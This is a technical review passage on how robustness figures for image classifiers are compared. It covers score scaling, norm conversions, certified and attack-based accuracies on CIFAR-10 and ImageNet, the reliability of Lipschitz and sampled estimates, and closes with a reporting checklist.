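
### Scores, pixels and test images

Published figures often differ for reasons unrelated to robustness, the simplest being the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 multiplies its gradient norms and Lipschitz constant by 10 but leaves every true radius unchanged. A table that compares models by gradient norm or Lipschitz constant alone would therefore show the rescaled network as ten times as sensitive.

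Using softmax probabilities instead of scores makes even the ratio depend on scale. In the two-input network at (0.5, 0), the difference between the two probabilities divided by the norm of its gradient is about 0.59. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this ratio to about 551, because the probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of their difference almost vanishes.

Robustness figures also depend on the input units. Many networks normalise an image by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.1 in pixel values from 0 to 1 becomes 0.4 in normalised units. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, an ℓ2 ball in normalised units is an ellipsoid in pixel units, so no single factor converts the radius.

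Equal ℓ2 radii are not equally demanding for images of different sizes. A perturbation spread evenly over an ImageNet image changes each value by a seventh as much as one with the same ℓ2 norm spread evenly over a CIFAR image.

A reported robustness radius can't exceed the **sampling or certification radius R**, so two models that both have a reported radius of 0.5 when R is 0.5 may not be equally robust. Averages hide this, so a comparison should use the same R for every model and report how many results equal R.

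The choice of test images adds statistical error. A robust accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 random test images and about 0.8 points with 10,000. Testing both models on the same images and comparing them image by image usually reduces the error in the estimated difference between their robust accuracies.

Leaving out misclassified images can make the better model look worse. Suppose A classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, each with a radius of 0.5. B matches A on those images and also classifies 30 harder ones correctly, each with a radius of 0.1. B is at least as good on every image, yet the average radius over correctly classified images is 0.5 for A and 0.37 for B. If misclassified images count as zero, the averages are 0.30 for A and 0.33 for B.

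Mean radius and certified accuracy can also rank models differently. If one model has a certified radius of 1.0 on half the images and zero on the rest, and another has 0.4 on every image, the first has the higher mean (0.5 versus 0.4). At a radius of 0.3, however, the first certifies 50% of images and the second 100%. When misclassified images are given a radius of zero, the mean radius is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it depends on certified accuracy at every radius.

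Real curves cross too. Hu and colleagues list these certified accuracies, in percent, for two CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images:

| Network | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| AOL | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |

LipNeXt certifies more images at the two smaller radii and AOL at the largest. Linear interpolation puts the crossing near 83/255.

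Attack-based rankings also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied AutoAttack's ℓ2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places, but only one pair of models swapped order at a budget above the standard one. Most of the ℓ∞ changes must therefore occur at smaller budgets, where differences in accuracy on unperturbed images matter more.

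Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area obtained by using the most robust model for each image. This avoids choosing a single budget, but the ranking still depends on the norm, the attacks and the models in the pool. For a user who cares about one radius, the curve's value at that radius is more useful than the area under it.

### Converting between norms

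For a perturbation δ of d coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d·‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand inequality is an equality when every coordinate changes by the same amount. The two inequalities give a safe conversion for each kind of result:

| Known result | What follows in the other norm |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 certificate r | ℓ∞ certificate r/√d |
| ℓ∞ certificate r | ℓ2 certificate r |
| ℓ2 attack distance a | ℓ∞ attack distance of at most a |
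| ℓ∞ attack distance a | ℓ2 attack distance of at most √d·a |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate guarantees an ℓ∞ radius smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.4. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 therefore guarantees only about 0.65/255 in ℓ∞. Guaranteeing the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way would require an ℓ2 certificate of 1.74, and guaranteeing 4/255 on ImageNet would require one of 6.1.

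The true ℓ∞ radius may be much larger than the converted certificate, because the conversion assumes the worst ℓ2 perturbation spreads evenly over all pixels. A small converted radius is therefore not evidence of weakness in ℓ∞. For attacks, measuring the actual perturbation in both norms is better, since the result is never worse than the converted bound.

### Current certified and attack-based results

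RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 of the leaderboard's models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), keeps 75.28% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *MeanSparse* also reported a record of 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255.

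The table lists these figures alongside the certified results for LipNeXt, the largest of the Lipschitz networks described earlier. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 model used generated training images.

| Dataset | Type of result | Norm and radius | Robust or certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | certificate | ℓ2, 36/255 (0.141) | 81.7 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | certificate | ℓ2, 108/255 (0.424) | 55.8 | 92.7 |
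| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, mean of 20 models | ℓ2, 0.5 | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 |
| ImageNet | certificate | ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet | certificate | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4 | 41.0 |
| ImageNet | AutoAttack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.1 | – |

Brau and colleagues put the best attack-based result on CIFAR-10 at 74%, probably referring to the model with 73.71% that led the leaderboard before MeanSparse. MeanSparse, a modification that Amini and colleagues applied to models others had already trained, suppresses small variations in a network's internal features around their mean. This can also mask gradients, so the gain of 1.57 points is worth confirming with an attack designed for this defence. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

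The 81.7% certified accuracy and the 75.3% accuracy under attack are not directly comparable because they use different norms and radii. Converted to ℓ∞, the certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about a twelfth of the attack's 8/255. On ImageNet, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255, about a sixth of the 4/255 that AutoAttack uses. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack therefore doesn't measure, on either dataset, how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof.

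The ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 allow a fairer comparison. LipNeXt's certified accuracy can't increase with the radius, so at 0.5 it is at most 55.8%. That is at least 20 points below the average robust accuracy of the 20 attacked models. This gap could have three causes:

- AutoAttack misses some adversarial examples, so the attacked models are less robust than they seem.
- LipNeXt's certificates are smaller than its true radii.
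- Restricting the slope makes the network less robust at this radius than the best adversarially trained ones.

The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes. That would require attacking LipNeXt at the same radius and finding tight certificates for the other models.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is easier to interpret for a single model, where it is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly but that were neither successfully attacked nor certified as robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both certified and AutoAttack accuracy for its models, and *LipShiFT* (2025) runs AutoAttack on Lipschitz networks at 36/255, the usual certified radius. If accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy on the same images, at least one of the figures is wrong.

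Other certification methods may outperform LipNeXt. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims 84.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 and 78.2% at 0.5, with 90.1% ordinary accuracy. These results exceed LipNeXt's and close the 20-point gap if they are unconditional ℓ2 certificates for the whole classifier. But if the certificates hold only when the data follow the assumed mixture, they are weaker and don't belong in the same ranking.

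*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) compares its method with randomized smoothing and reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with noise level σ = 0.25. To certify that radius with standard smoothing, the classifier would have to give the same label to about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of each image. Either the certificate uses more information than these labels, perhaps a Lipschitz bound on the network, or the figure is wrong.

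Ordinary accuracy also needs to be compared with that of an undefended model. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best undefended model of any kind, but 7.6 points less accurate than an undefended model with a matching architecture. On ImageNet, the differences were 17.9 and 8.5 points. The CIFAR-10 matches are rough, since more than half use a related architecture instead of the same one. Either comparison is valid, but if a paper reports neither, readers cannot tell how much the defence reduced accuracy.

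### Do Lipschitz estimates rank models as attacks do?

Estimates can get every radius wrong and still rank models correctly. Direct evidence for this from 2025 and 2026 covers very few models. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compared its proved local bounds with PGD failure rates and found close agreement, but it tested only two networks, which random guessing would rank correctly half the time.

Ranking four CIFAR-10 models by gradient norm, as described in the section on CLEVER, matched the CW attack's order for five of six pairs. A random ranking would match at least five pairs one time in six. In the original CLEVER experiments, the scores reversed the order of two of the three ImageNet networks.

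A larger test supports fast scores in general, though not Lipschitz estimates specifically. *Auto-ART* ranked ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with RDI, a score that needs no attack. Kendall's τ between this ranking and AutoAttack's was 0.82, which means the two ordered about four of the 45 pairs of models differently. RDI was about 30 times faster than AutoAttack.

The reported 95% interval for τ, 0.71 to 0.93, is probably too narrow for predicting how well RDI would rank other models. *Auto-ART* calculated it from ten models with five random seeds each, and repeating a test on the same model adds little evidence about other models. All ten models are also established defences, so the result doesn't show how RDI would rank a model that masks its gradients.

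Different attacks can rank the same models differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) evaluated many image classifiers with two attack protocols and found a rank correlation of 0.64. Under AutoAttack, average robustness fell from 0.2 to 0.04 because almost all the models collapsed. When most models have nearly zero robust accuracy, small differences between them mean little, and no estimate can be expected to reproduce their order exactly.

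In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), classifiers trained with a limit on their slopes ranked differently under two attacks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A support vector machine performed best under PGD, while a model that compares images with learned prototypes performed best under the single-step FGSM attack. The PGD ranking is more credible because PGD is the stronger attack. The paper can't certify which model is more robust, because it enforced the slope limit only at sampled points during training.

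A convincing test would use dozens of models, including some with masked gradients, and compare each estimate with the smallest adversarial distance found by several adaptive attacks. It should report how often the estimate correctly ranks two models whose intervals do not overlap, because only for those pairs is it known which model is more robust.

### Sampled scores as a screening tool

Even without a guarantee, a sampled score can help someone with hundreds of candidate models quickly choose which to attack first. It is most likely to be useful when the models share an architecture and training method, because the score's errors may then be similar enough to cancel in a comparison. It can also help identify images on which a model's margin is small compared with its gradients.

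Sampled scores often take at least as much computation as attacks, although the usual argument for them is that they take less. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, and their largest attack ensemble uses 12,000 queries per image. For each rival class, CLEVER needs about a million queries with its original 500 batches and about 100,000 with 50. Its samples can run in parallel, unlike the steps of an attack, so the difference in running time may be smaller. Only scores that use very few gradients, such as the single-gradient ratio with two queries, are clearly faster than attacks.

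More seriously, the errors are systematic. Gradient masking raises sampled scores, so choosing the models with the highest scores may favour those that mask their gradients. For example, the CLEVER score rose for the MNIST network with bounded ReLUs while the attack distance fell. *Auto-ART*'s separate check for masking detected 11 of 12 configurations known to have it. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%, so the check may miss a substantial share of masked configurations.

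Even when errors are random, the highest of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose 20 models have the same true radius and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20%. The highest score will be about 37% too high on average, so it shouldn't be used as evidence of that model's robustness. Rerunning the estimate with new random samples would correct only the part of the error that comes from sampling.

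Sampled scores are reasonable for choosing which models to test first, but not for rejecting models or reporting their robustness. It also makes sense to attack a random selection of the low-scoring models. If many of them turn out to be more robust than the high-scoring ones, the score doesn't rank that collection reliably.

### Reporting checklist

A report that compares the robustness of two or more models should:

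- State whether each figure is a certificate, an attack result or a sampled estimate. For a statistical certificate, give the confidence level and the number of samples.
- Give the norm, the radius, the input dimensions and the range of pixel values, and say whether distances apply before or after normalisation.
- Identify the exact classifier tested, including any random noise or preprocessing, and its number format.
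- Use the same test images for every model, and state how many there are and how the averages treat misclassified images.
- Report both certified and attacked accuracy for each model at the same radius. Where possible, show both curves over a range of radii.
- Publish the certificate and attack distance for each image, and count the images on which each model is provably more robust and those that remain undecided.
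- Name the attacks and give their budgets, steps and restarts. Describe any attack adapted to the defence and any signs of masked gradients.
- Name the bounding method, its time limit and its value of R. State how many images reached the time limit or the cap.
- For sampled scores, give R, the number and size of the batches, the rival classes and the random seeds.
- Report ordinary accuracy, the accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture, the number of parameters and any extra training data.
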